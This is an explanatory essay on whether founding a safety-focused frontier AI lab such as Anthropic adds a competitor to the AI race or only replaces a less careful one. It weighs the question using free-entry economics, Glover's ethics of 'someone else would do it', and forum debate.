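# Does a new safety-focused AI lab replace another frontier developer or add one to the race?

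## The question and the two models

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is an organisation whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model matches the most capable models of its day or comes within a stated distance of them. Some people have founded or joined such organisations because they expect AI to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and think a careful developer at the front can make that less likely. A safety-motivated lab is a frontier developer whose founders give reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for building it. The most debated example is Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models.

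An obvious objection to a new safety-focused AI lab is that it speeds up the development it warns about. Founders and staff often answer that a less careful developer would otherwise take the lab's place. Critics reply that the place would have stayed empty, so the lab adds a competitor to a race that was already too fast. Much of the dispute is about whether the lab is as careful as it claims, but this part is about what determines the number of frontier developers and whether founding another changes it.

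### What a frontier developer needs

Developers train and run their models on specialised chips, whose computing power analysts measure in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of how much computing power each developer uses. According to its *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google designs, which together provide 2 million H100-equivalents.

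Spending on that scale takes outside capital. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed roughly $800 billion to future computing, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November and another $26 billion through a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

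A lab also needs people who know how to train very large models. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It began with a handful of researchers, and at that stage who they were mattered more than how many people the lab employed.

Few organisations can assemble all of this. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. It treated Google, which was then planning to raise $80 billion for its own build-out, as a threat to that lead. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use cover five leading labs. Whether any Chinese firm belongs on the list depends on how far behind the leaders a developer can be and still count, so any count of frontier developers has to state its cut-off. In October 2026 the best model with downloadable weights on Epoch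 AI's measure of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On that measure, a three-month cut-off would exclude Z.ai and a one-year cut-off would include it.

### How Anthropic began

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI called GPT-3 the most powerful language model to date. "A handful of OpenAI colleagues" were also leaving, to start a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* lists ten others who left at around that time. Most of them went on to Anthropic, including Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Tom Brown.

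Seven of those who left founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not get on. Yet OpenAI described its mission in the December announcement as AI that is safe and benefits all humanity, so labs' stated intentions may be a poor basis for ranking them.

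The new company raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic (2021) said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" towards large AI systems that people could steer and interpret, and Dario Amodei expected to concentrate on research for the time being. A second round raised $580 million for what Anthropic called large-scale experimental infrastructure.

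Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two years after the company's founding, is the fullest early statement of why a safety group should build large models. The company wrote that a major reason it exists is its belief that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", which "requires an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety". The supporting reasons are mostly technical. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to test a method on increasingly large models to learn how it behaves as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it.

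In the same essay, Anthropic acknowledged that its own safety work could bring dangerous systems into use sooner. It wanted to avoid this, but it also did not want its researchers stuck with systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

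This rationale does not mention Anthropic replacing another developer. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that the frontier would have had one fewer developer without Anthropic. The same is true of the company's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which rivals compete on safety because a careful lab has shown that care can be good for business. Both are claims about the good the lab does. They don't establish how much harm to weigh against that good, which depends greatly on whether another developer would have taken Anthropic's place.

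### The replacement argument

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than "to cede that ground ...".

Spelled out, the replacement argument runs as follows.

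1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the safety-motivated lab exists.
2. If the lab did not exist, another developer would hold its place at the frontier. **(This is the premise in dispute.)**
3. That other developer would be less careful.
4. It is better for a more careful developer to hold a given place than for a less careful one to hold it.
5. Therefore founding the lab is justified, or at any rate does less harm than it appears to do.

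People contest the other premises as well. Opponents of frontier AI development deny that powerful AI is inevitable. Others doubt that the safety-motivated lab is much more careful than its rivals. Jacob Coxon, for example, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Those arguments are about the technology and the labs' conduct, while the replacement premise is a claim about an industry, so we can examine it with the sort of evidence used to study airlines or chipmakers.

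Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, a new lab may add a developer to the race rather than replace one. This is easy to miss because the first claim seems to settle the question. Suppose three companies are certain to build powerful AI. The technology is then coming regardless, but it is possible that no other company would have become the fourth if the new lab had stayed out. The phrase "cede that ground" assumes that another developer would have taken the new lab's place. One might have, but that has to be shown separately. The word "ground" is also ambiguous, since it can mean several things, from a rank in the race to a share of the world's chips.

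If another developer would otherwise have held the lab's place, the founders can fairly say that the lab does less harm than a simple count of competitors suggests. The stronger claim that founding it was justified requires more, including some assurance that the lab will stay more careful than that developer would have been, even once it has investors and customers to satisfy.

The same premise also matters when an existing lab considers slowing down, because a lab that expects rivals to take its place has little reason to do so. Huamani reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Yet three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's share-sale filing and concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would adopt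 the rest of its slowdown plan only if the whole industry did.

### Two models of the frontier

On the fixed-slot model, outside conditions set the number of frontier developers. The limiting condition might be the supply of chips, how much money investors will put into the field, or how many suppliers customers will support. A new lab takes a place that another would have filled, so the number of competitors is the same as it would have been without it.

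On the additive model, a new lab adds a competitor without displacing any of the others. The founders create its position in the race by raising money and hiring staff, and that position would not exist without them.

Most people who think about it for long end up somewhere between, so it helps to have a number. The displacement fraction, written *d*, is how much of the new lab's place in the race another developer would have filled. It runs from 0, where the lab is purely additive, to 1, where a substitute would have filled the place completely. Let *n* be the number of other frontier developers alongside the new lab. Then:

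- with the new lab, the frontier has *n* + 1 developers;
- without it, the frontier would have had *n* + *d*;
- so the lab's net addition is (*n* + 1) − (*n* + *d*) = 1 − *d*.

The fixed-slot model makes the net addition zero, and the additive model makes it one. A value such as 0.5 could mean that, without the new lab, there was an even chance of a full-sized substitute appearing. It could also mean that a substitute would certainly have appeared, but with half the new lab's strength or only for the second half of the period in question. These situations are not equally dangerous, and a single fraction doesn't distinguish them, but giving one is still more honest than treating the answer as yes or no.

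### Three labs and a fourth

Suppose three frontier labs exist, A, B and C. Researchers worried about safety start a fourth, D, which reaches the frontier. Let E be a less careful lab that might have reached the frontier instead.

| | Fixed-slot model (*d* = 1) | Additive model (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| World with D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| World without D | A, B, C, E | A, B, C |
| Difference D makes | D stands where E would have stood | One more competitor |

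Under the fixed-slot model, we compare D's conduct with E's. D can cut corners and release models early and still be an improvement if E would have been worse. Under the additive model, E is irrelevant, and we compare a world with four labs to one with three. Here D can be the most careful of the four and still leave the world in more danger, if the pressure it puts on A, B and C outweighs any benefit from its research and example. How far *d* has to fall before D increases the danger depends on how much safer D is than E and how much harm an extra competitor does.

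The main difficulty in settling the dispute is that the table's top row is the same in both columns. Under either model, A, B, C and D exist and E never came into being, so observing which developers exist can't show which model is right.

For the same reason, comparing the world with D to the world before its founding does not help much. The argument requires a comparison with the world as it would otherwise have been at the same date. The number of labs rose from three to four when D arrived, but if investors and customers had by then become ready to support a fourth lab, E would have made it four anyway, and a before-and-after count would wrongly attribute the increase to D. A flat count can mislead in the opposite direction. If C gives up in the year D arrives, the number stays at three. D may have driven C out, but C may equally have been failing already, in which case there would have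 been two labs without D, and D added one.

For Anthropic, *d* may well be higher in late 2026 than in 2022, because others would have had five years to use the money, chips and customers that went to Anthropic. In 2022, a world without Anthropic would lack a research company with an unreleased model. The seven founders would still exist in that world, and they might have stayed at OpenAI and made it safer or faster.

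Someone deciding whether to join Anthropic in 2026 faces a different comparison, because the company will exist whether or not that person takes the job. The alternative is that the next candidate on the hiring list takes it, and the answer for one job can differ from the answer for the whole company.

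## The case that frontier positions are fixed in number

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has publicly defended careful frontier labs since at least 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and disclosed in 2023 that she held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that July, "I'm not exactly a neutral party here." His arguments are still worth setting out in detail, partly because he concedes a good deal.

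### Developers who would race anyway

In 2023 Karnofsky listed a "successful, careful AI lab" as one of four kinds of work that could lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, alongside alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), safety standards and information security. He thought a moderately competitive lab that worried much more about safety than its peers could earn money for safety research and work out practices that other companies would copy. Its staff would gain experience and credibility they could use elsewhere. If the lab got several months ahead, it could use the lead to have its AI systems do safety research. He thought it need not speed the field up much, because it could make large profits without releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already had.

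He also called this the trickiest item on his list and the one with the greatest potential for harm. Anyone who helps a lab stay in the race is relying on its leaders to avoid doing enormous damage, and Karnofsky knew no failsafe way for outsiders to tell whether they will. Until the systems become dangerous enough to threaten humanity's survival, those leaders will always have an argument for moving fast and raising money now so that they can do good later. His rule about releases has also become harder to follow. By 2025 he was telling Wiblin that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world, and a lab in that position can follow the rule only by holding its best models back.

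His answer to the charge that anyone who helps an AI lab is part of the problem bears on the number of developers. He granted that a world in which many people help seems worse than one in which hardly anyone does, but he thought the better world was unattainable. Most of the people advancing the technology do not believe in the danger or do not care about it, so their plans do not depend on what the worried minority decides.

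In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky tells Wiblin that the AI race is nothing like a prisoner's dilemma, because too many developers have no wish to slow down. Many people who worry about AI picture it as one, in which every developer would like to go slowly but speeds up for fear of the others. If they were right, racing would be like dropping litter, something that people who think alike should all refrain from. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic announced it was leaving the race, its rivals would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

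Karnofsky then imagined that everyone who shares his fears refused to be involved with AI companies. He predicted "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", and expected the remaining developers to "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". He would like progress to be slower, other things being equal, but he thought slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

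He refers to "a lot of the talent", not all of it, so even on his account the replacement is incomplete. He also describes existing developers absorbing what Anthropic leaves behind, which would leave the frontier with one fewer developer and make the others larger. His account doesn't include Lab E, the less careful newcomer. And he was talking about an established company leaving in 2025, which tells us little about whether anyone would have filled its place when it was a start-up.

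A 2026 forum post objects that critics who say Anthropic sped up AI often argue as if "nothing" would have existed in its place. The author thought the likelier alternative was a frontier with just OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and doubted that it would have had as much safety testing or money for safety work. The author was uncertain whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. It's fair to ask critics to name the world they are comparing ours with. But the post's alternative has no substitute for Anthropic, so it has fewer frontier developers than ours, as the additive model predicts.

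### How free entry sets the number

Karnofsky's argument depends on what rival developers want. Economists can reach a stronger conclusion from the profit motive alone, and in their version lab E does appear.

Suppose the firms in an industry earn a combined profit of 100 and share it equally. To enter, each firm must spend 22, a sunk cost that it cannot recover if it leaves. Firms keep entering as long as one more can expect to earn back its 22. The table shows what each firm has left after paying to enter, for combined profits of 100 and 150.

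| Firms in the industry | Each firm's gain or loss, profit of 100 | Each firm's gain or loss, profit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +11.3 | +28.0 |
| 4 | +3.0 | +15.5 |
| 5 | −2.0 | +8.0 |
| 6 | −5.3 | +3.0 |
| 7 | −7.7 | −0.6 |

With 100 to share, four firms fit, because a fifth would lose money. With 150, six fit. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, state the rule in a form that also covers industries where profit is not a fixed pot. Let π(*N*) be what each firm earns, after its set-up cost, when *N* firms are in the market. The number that free entry produces, *N*ᵉ, satisfies two conditions:

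- π(*N*ᵉ) ≥ 0, so no firm in the market would have done better by staying out;
- π(*N*ᵉ + 1) < 0, so no firm outside would gain by coming in.

Suppose the founders of one of the four firms decide on principle not to start it. The remaining three firms earn 33.3 each. A new entrant would lower that to 25 each, which still more than covers its cost of 22, so another firm enters. The industry ends up with four firms either way, so *d* is 1.

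The number of frontier positions is fixed only for a given level of profit. If profits rise from 100 to 150, the industry grows from four firms to six, no matter which founders take part.

The economist John Sutton built a general theory of industry structure on reasoning of this kind. *Technology and Market Structure* (Sutton 2001) starts from the assumptions that firms will not pursue loss-making strategies (the "survivor principle") and that if a profitable opportunity exists, some firm will take it (the "arbitrage principle"). The arbitrage principle is very close to the disputed premise of the replacement argument. A believer in fixed slots can therefore argue that the premise describes how industries generally work and requires no special assumption about AI.

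The example with a pot of 100 overstates the room for newcomers in one respect, because competition usually shrinks the pot. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out a basic version of Sutton's model in which customers spend a total of *S* whatever the price, and each firm decides how much to produce. With *N* firms, each earns *S*/*N*² before subtracting its entry cost *K*, so the number of firms is the square root of *S*/*K*, rounded down. If customers spend 1,600 and entry costs 100, four firms each earn exactly 100 and break even, while a fifth would cut everyone's earnings to 64. For the market to support eight firms, customers would have to spend 6,400, four times as much. Fiercer price competition leaves room for fewer firms, and if firms undercut each other down to the cost of production, the market can support only one firm with a sunk cost to recover.

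### When firms compete by spending more

The cost of entering frontier AI has risen along with the market, as Anthropic's growing computing bills show, so the fixed entry cost assumed so far does not apply. Sutton separates sunk costs that technology imposes, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, from those that firms choose, such as research and advertising. Where customers care a lot about quality, a larger market gives each firm a reason to spend more on being the best, and new entrants have to match that spending.

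If profit in the first example grows from 100 to 150 and the cost of developing a competitive product rises in proportion, from 22 to 33, four firms would earn 37.5 each and cover their costs, but five would earn only 30 each and lose money. The market would be 50 percent larger and still have room for only four firms.

Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed that when products differ in quality, the number of firms that can coexist may have an upper limit. In some versions of the theory, that limit holds however large the market becomes. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *A simple model of natural oligopoly with an unlimited number of firms*, points out that those versions assume that quality is bounded and that customers differ little in what they will pay for it. Without these two assumptions, the number of firms in his model can grow with the market. Neither assumption clearly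 fits AI, since there is no known ceiling on model quality and customers range from people who pay nothing to companies that pay very large sums.

In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) found some evidence for the broader pattern. They compared markets where sunk costs come mainly from technology with markets where firms raise them through advertising or research. The second kind had a higher minimum level of concentration, and that minimum fell more slowly as markets grew. Competitive spending appeared to make entry harder and, in relatively large markets, to block it altogether.

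Sutton's theory partly supports the fixed-slot model. It explains why the frontier might hold only a handful of developers despite the vast sums at stake, but it limits only the maximum number of firms, and an industry can have fewer. As Sheldon notes, once firms sell differentiated products, the theory gives only a minimum level of concentration, because several outcomes are possible for the same market. An existing firm might take up a profitable opportunity by adding a second product. The arbitrage principle would still hold, but there would be one firm fewer than if a new firm had entered. This is close to what Karnofsky expects of Anthropic's rivals.

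### What the derivation assumes

Mankiw and Whinston's model assumes an unlimited supply of identical potential entrants, each ready to pay the set-up cost as soon as a place would be profitable. The result can still hold if entrants differ somewhat in ability. If the original founders could set up the fourth firm for 22 and their best available substitute would have to spend 24, the substitute still enters because the fourth place earns 25, and *d* stays at 1. If the substitute would have to spend 30, it stays out, the industry has three firms, and *d* falls to 0.

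Sutton makes a similar assumption in his "symmetry principle", under which an entrant's strategy in a market does not depend on who it is or what it has done in other markets. That is reasonable for a theory meant to cover many industries, but it fits Anthropic's beginnings badly because the founders' main asset was that several of them had just helped build GPT-3. Few other groups could have offered investors that experience in 2021, though more people have similar experience now.

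The argument also requires that the entrant not change the size of the market. Suppose four firms share a profit of 100, and a fifth, D, arrives with a product so useful that it brings in new customers and raises the total to 110. Each of the five then earns 22, just enough to cover its costs. Without D, the total would have stayed at 100, and five firms would have earned only 20 each, so the market would have supported only four. D has therefore added a firm, however many others were waiting to enter. A lab whose models lead businesses to spend much more on AI may do the same, and may make room for other labs too.

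Finally, the theory assumes that investors are guided by expected profit. A funder who wants to reduce the risks of AI may back a fifth lab in a market with room for four and accept a loss of 2. The other four have already spent their entry money, so they stay as long as they earn anything, and the industry has five firms. Commercial investors can have mixed motives as well. Amazon, for example, invested in Anthropic and also sells it computing power. Whether either kind of investor would otherwise have backed someone else depends on the particular investors and cannot be determined from the theory.

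In the longer run, the market may correct for the extra firm. When factories wear out or models go out of date, a firm that cannot expect to recover the cost of replacing them drops out. Frontier developers face that cost with every generation of models, which favours the fixed-slot view. But exit can be slow. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compared 31 chemical products and found that, for a given market size and cost of entry, those with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers, as one would expect if firms stay on because they have already paid for their plants.

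### Why free entry can produce too many firms

In the economics of free entry, a full set of competitors is often an inefficient market outcome, though people who use the replacement argument tend to treat it as a given.

Mankiw and Whinston found that when all firms in a market sell the same thing, more firms tend to enter than would be best for society. They call the cause business stealing. A newcomer takes some of its customers from existing firms, which then produce less. The newcomer counts all of its revenue as a gain, but society gains only from the extra output and bears the cost of setting up another firm. In their simplest example, with a straight-line demand curve, the best number of firms *N*\* and the number under free entry *N*ᵉ are related by (*N*\* + 1)³ = (*N*ᵉ + 1)², so seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best.

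The same example shows how a new firm can displace some of its rivals' output without replacing any of them. If 100 units would sell at cost price, three firms sell 25 each, or 75 in all. With a fourth firm, each sells 20, or 80 in all. Total sales rise by only 5 because the original three cut back by 15 between them. The market gains a whole firm, but three quarters of that firm's output replaces what the others would have sold anyway.

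When products differ, however, a new firm gives customers a choice they didn't have, and it cannot collect the full value of that choice in profit. Mankiw and Whinston found that this can outweigh business stealing, so that too few firms enter. A careful lab could plausibly claim to offer such uncaptured value, if customers want a careful supplier or if rivals learn from its methods. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended the excess-entry result to a wider class of markets and also found that too few firms enter where a newcomer leads the others to produce more. That would be a reason to welcome newcomers if the product were ordinary, but critics of the race fear more output from everyone because the technology might cause a catastrophe. None of these models accounts for danger to third parties.

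Someone who accepts the fixed-slot model should support limits that apply to every developer. In the model, one founder's restraint achieves nothing because another founder enters instead. A licence fee or an entry tax does reduce the number of firms, because it raises the cost of entry for all of them. In the first example, raising that cost from 22 to 26 eliminates the fourth place. Mankiw and Whinston suggest this remedy for markets with too much entry. The belief that a vacant place would be filled is therefore a reason both to found a careful lab and to want the government to close the place, and it is hard to see how anyone could accept the first reason and dismiss the second.

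### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

To many people this argument sounds like a familiar excuse. A hired killer can truthfully say that the client would have found somebody else. If that is no defence, it is not obvious why a similar claim should help the founders of an AI lab.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover took the excuse more seriously than most in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover saw that a guard at Bergen-Belsen could make the same excuse. He also thought the argument very hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he was inclined to do.

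Glover was not persuaded by the popular reply "What if everybody did the same?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a fair description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person is waiting to take the job. If every scientist in exactly that position accepted, the outcome would be the same as if only this one did. Karnofsky reasons similarly when he denies that racing is like littering, since his abstaining would not lead the other developers to abstain.

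Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a job can look for more useful work, while the rival who takes it might never have done any. A refusal on principle can also affect colleagues, because acts of moral independence, Glover wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Someone who accepts makes the field a little more respectable and will look like a hypocrite when campaigning against it. These effects can build on themselves, as when votes for a small party persuade others that it is worth voting for. Glover called such processes spirals. In AI, when respected safety researchers start a frontier lab, other researchers may conclude that building frontier AI is acceptable for people who worry about it. If several groups then start labs, each wrongly sure that it is only taking the place of someone worse, they add several competitors to the race.

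Glover's scientist also considers defending his choice to take the job by working as slowly as he dares. Glover warned that the constant deceit this would require would be hard to confine to one part of a person's life. A safety-motivated lab does not need to deceive anyone, but it cannot use this defence either, because if it works slowly it loses the place it was founded to hold. It has to do the job about as fast as lab E would and still be better in other ways.

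Glover also dealt with harms that are real but tiny. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit does any villager a noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each person is responsible for a share of the total harm, which he called the principle of divisibility. By the same principle, the replacement argument can't treat a small net addition to the race as zero. If *d* is 0.9, the new lab still adds a net tenth of a developer, and that tenth has to be counted.

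Not everyone accepts that consequences settle the matter. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if lies go on to rule the world. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related idea by imagining a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, when soldiers will otherwise kill all twenty. Williams thought the right choice was not obvious, though he did not say that the traveller must refuse. He also thought that people lose part of their integrity if they treat their own horror at the act as just an unpleasant feeling. Glover replied that other people may be harmed when someone refuses in order to keep their own hands clean. For someone who shares Solzhenitsyn's view, the value of *d* hardly matters, because building a dangerous technology would be wrong even if someone else were certain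 to build it instead.

There is a separate dispute about fairness. Glover held that failing to do one's part is unfair only when it makes things harder for the others, as when one person stops pushing a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, answers that people who care about fairness think such a failure matters even when no one else bears a heavier burden. On that view, if other researchers are holding back from frontier work for the sake of safety, a group that goes ahead may wrong them even if it doesn't speed up the race.

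The most damaging reply to the fixed-slot model is to dispute its factual premise that someone else would fill the position, rather than its ethics. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in its early days taught that a surgeon does less good than the number of operations suggests, since another surgeon would have performed many of them. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, withdrew much of this. He wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, often nobody fills it, because no suitable substitute is available. Glover's scientist was right about his replacement only because Glover stipulated that an equally good candidate was waiting, just as Mankiw and Whinston stipulated identical entrants. Applying the model to a frontier lab requires evidence that such a replacement exists.

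## The case that a new lab adds a competitor

In January 2020 a group at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which describe the regular way a language model improves as its developer adds data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Four of its authors, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, later helped found Anthropic. Brown was also the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Mankiw and Whinston's free-entry model requires a supply of equally able firms ready to enter the market, but in 2021 very few people could have matched these four.

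### A short queue

The large technology companies had far more money and chips than any start-up, but they were slow to commit them to giant language models. The journalist Karen Hao describes the delay in *Empire of AI*, her history of OpenAI. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one enormous model. Google's leaders did not act on the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. Chinese companies treated very large models as one project among many. DeepMind moved some resources towards language models, but Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley nobody besides OpenAI put huge sums into scaling before ChatGPT.

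Some of Anthropic's founders also thought they had limited time to start a lab. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws meant the cost of training a frontier model would keep going up, so anyone who wanted to leave and build one was "on a clock". The same time limit would have applied to lab E, the less careful newcomer in the replacement argument. A group that had not begun by 2021 or 2022 would have faced higher costs every year and might never have caught up. However, Google and Meta could afford the higher costs, and they spent the money after ChatGPT came out.

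A forum comment written after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 makes a similar point about the period since ChatGPT. The commenter saw "no strong evidence" that anyone outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was pursuing general AI anywhere near as effectively. The others might be start-ups that only looked like serious contenders, followers such as DeepSeek in China, or companies stuck on dead ends, as the commenter thought Meta was. Many people had tinkered with training a model to reason at length before it answers, but they put vast resources into the idea only after OpenAI showed that it worked. The commenter guessed that if just those three labs stopped, powerful AI might be delayed by five to ten years. Another reader thought that even fewer people mattered, because small teams with unpopular ideas made many of the breakthroughs. This reader doubted that someone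 else would have built the first GPT model a month later if Alec Radford had decided not to pursue it.

An older comment offers a reason why such teams are rare. The founders of the leading labs believed in general AI when it was nearly taboo among researchers, and they pursued it when there was little prospect of profit. The commenter thought that without them, ordinary businesses would have reached it later, perhaps by a few decades. Someone replied that this was "pretty false" because Meta and Inflection AI were also in the race, and Inflection was promising to train models a hundred times larger than GPT-4. They added that if the leading labs shut down, many of their staff would start new ones.

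That last point raises *d*, the displacement fraction, but it does not help the replacement argument much, because that argument depends on the substitute lab being less careful than Anthropic. If the same sort of people would have founded the substitute, it would have been about as careful.

The figure of five to ten years is one person's guess about three labs stopping together. If only Anthropic had been missing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have set a fast pace. The scarcity of teams is therefore stronger evidence that there would have been one fewer frontier developer than it is that progress would have been much slower. It is also stronger evidence about 2021 than about 2026, when several Chinese firms are months behind the leaders. Those firms may be that close because they follow the leaders' work, and if so, their position doesn't show that they could lead.

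Scarcity also affects how strong a substitute would be. One forum commenter compared the frontier to a running race whose organiser bars two of the three fastest runners. The race will take longer on average, even if slower runners take the empty lanes and the number of runners stays the same.

### One lab becomes two

When a new lab splits off from an existing one, former colleagues also become rivals. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab...*, a question on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two likely harms. Both halves would rush faster towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, while safety researchers elsewhere would get no matching boost. Competition between the halves would also lead each to neglect its own safety work in favour of making its models more capable.

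Anthropic's later history fits the first half of this story. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the most pivotal race in AI is between OpenAI and Anthropic. A few of OpenAI's own senior staff created Anthropic, now its closest rival. If they had stayed, OpenAI would still have raced Google, but there would be no race with Anthropic.

The LessWrong questioner also listed five considerations on the other side, and they differ a good deal in strength.

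A split may make people less productive. A company's staff would clearly achieve less if everyone worked alone. Another forum commenter made the same point using the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, whose concentrated effort produced much of the early progress in information technology. Suppose a lab of 100 researchers splits into groups of 70 and 30 that duplicate each other's work. The frontier then advances only as fast as the group of 70 can move it, which is slower than before. The slowdown lasts only while the two groups share a fixed pool of people and money. Anthropic has since hired thousands of people, so any loss from dividing the original team soon became small compared with what the new company brought in. The split alone does not show how much of that would otherwise have gone to rivals.

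The questioner also expected competition to speed up straightforward engineering, such as building larger models, but to make the lucky discovery of a wholly new method less likely. On that view, a split is dangerous if more scale is enough to reach transformative AI, but may help if at least one breakthrough is still missing. Anthropic's founders believed strongly in scale and had published some of the best evidence for it. If they were right, this argument counts against their split.

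Rival labs stop publishing their methods sooner, which slows everyone else down. Anthropic has said that it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's split from OpenAI caused labs to publish less, since OpenAI had its own commercial reasons for secrecy once it was selling access to GPT-3. Labs may also compete on safety, to prepare for regulation or to attract researchers who care about it. Anthropic hopes for this kind of competition, which it calls a "race to the top".

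The remaining consideration is that a competing lab was inevitable. If so, the questioner reasoned, a split does good as long as the new lab puts more of its effort into safety than the lab that would otherwise have appeared. This is the replacement argument again, but with a useful qualification, "except for the earlier founding", because the new lab may reach the frontier sooner than the inevitable one would have. If lab E would have reached the frontier two years after Anthropic did, it would have been there for only three of Anthropic's first five years at the frontier, so *d* for that period is at most 0.6. Anthropic would have been an extra competitor for the other two years.

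Comparing the world with a new lab to the world without it also means deciding where its founders and later recruits would otherwise have gone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. He added in a footnote that this comparison depends on what all of Anthropic's staff might be doing instead. Some would be at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, making those companies faster, more careful or both, and others might be in government or at non-profits. Carlsmith considers it a real worry that Anthropic absorbs too much of the available AI safety talent, and gives this as one reason why imagining the same landscape without the company can mislead.

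### Fewer labs to bring to an agreement

In 2026 a forum user argued that humanity would not be less likely to go extinct if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic. The user trusted OpenAI's leaders less and thought the other competitors would keep the race going anyway. But the user thought extinction would become less likely if Alphabet, Google's parent company, took over both. On this view, reducing the number of leading labs from three to two achieves little compared with reducing it to one.

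A commenter replied that this argument judges a single step as though no other could follow it. For the race to end, all but one of the leading companies have to drop out or lose their importance. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the front, two companies would have to do so, rather than the one if Anthropic had never existed. So the commenter considers a world without Anthropic better even if it still has a race, because it is closer to having none. The commenter made the same criticism of capability researchers who say there's no point in quitting because an identical researcher would replace them.

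The commenter gave two further reasons to prefer a shorter list. Two companies can reach an agreement more easily than three. A company in a two-way race also has more reason to spend on safety, because it is more likely to build the powerful system and benefit from its precautions. If the companies are evenly matched, each has a one-in-two chance of winning against one rival and a one-in-three chance against two.

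Adding labs could make an agreement much less likely. Suppose a pause works only if every lab accepts it, and each lab would accept with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. Two labs would both accept 49 percent of the time, three would all accept 34 percent of the time, and four would all accept 24 percent of the time.

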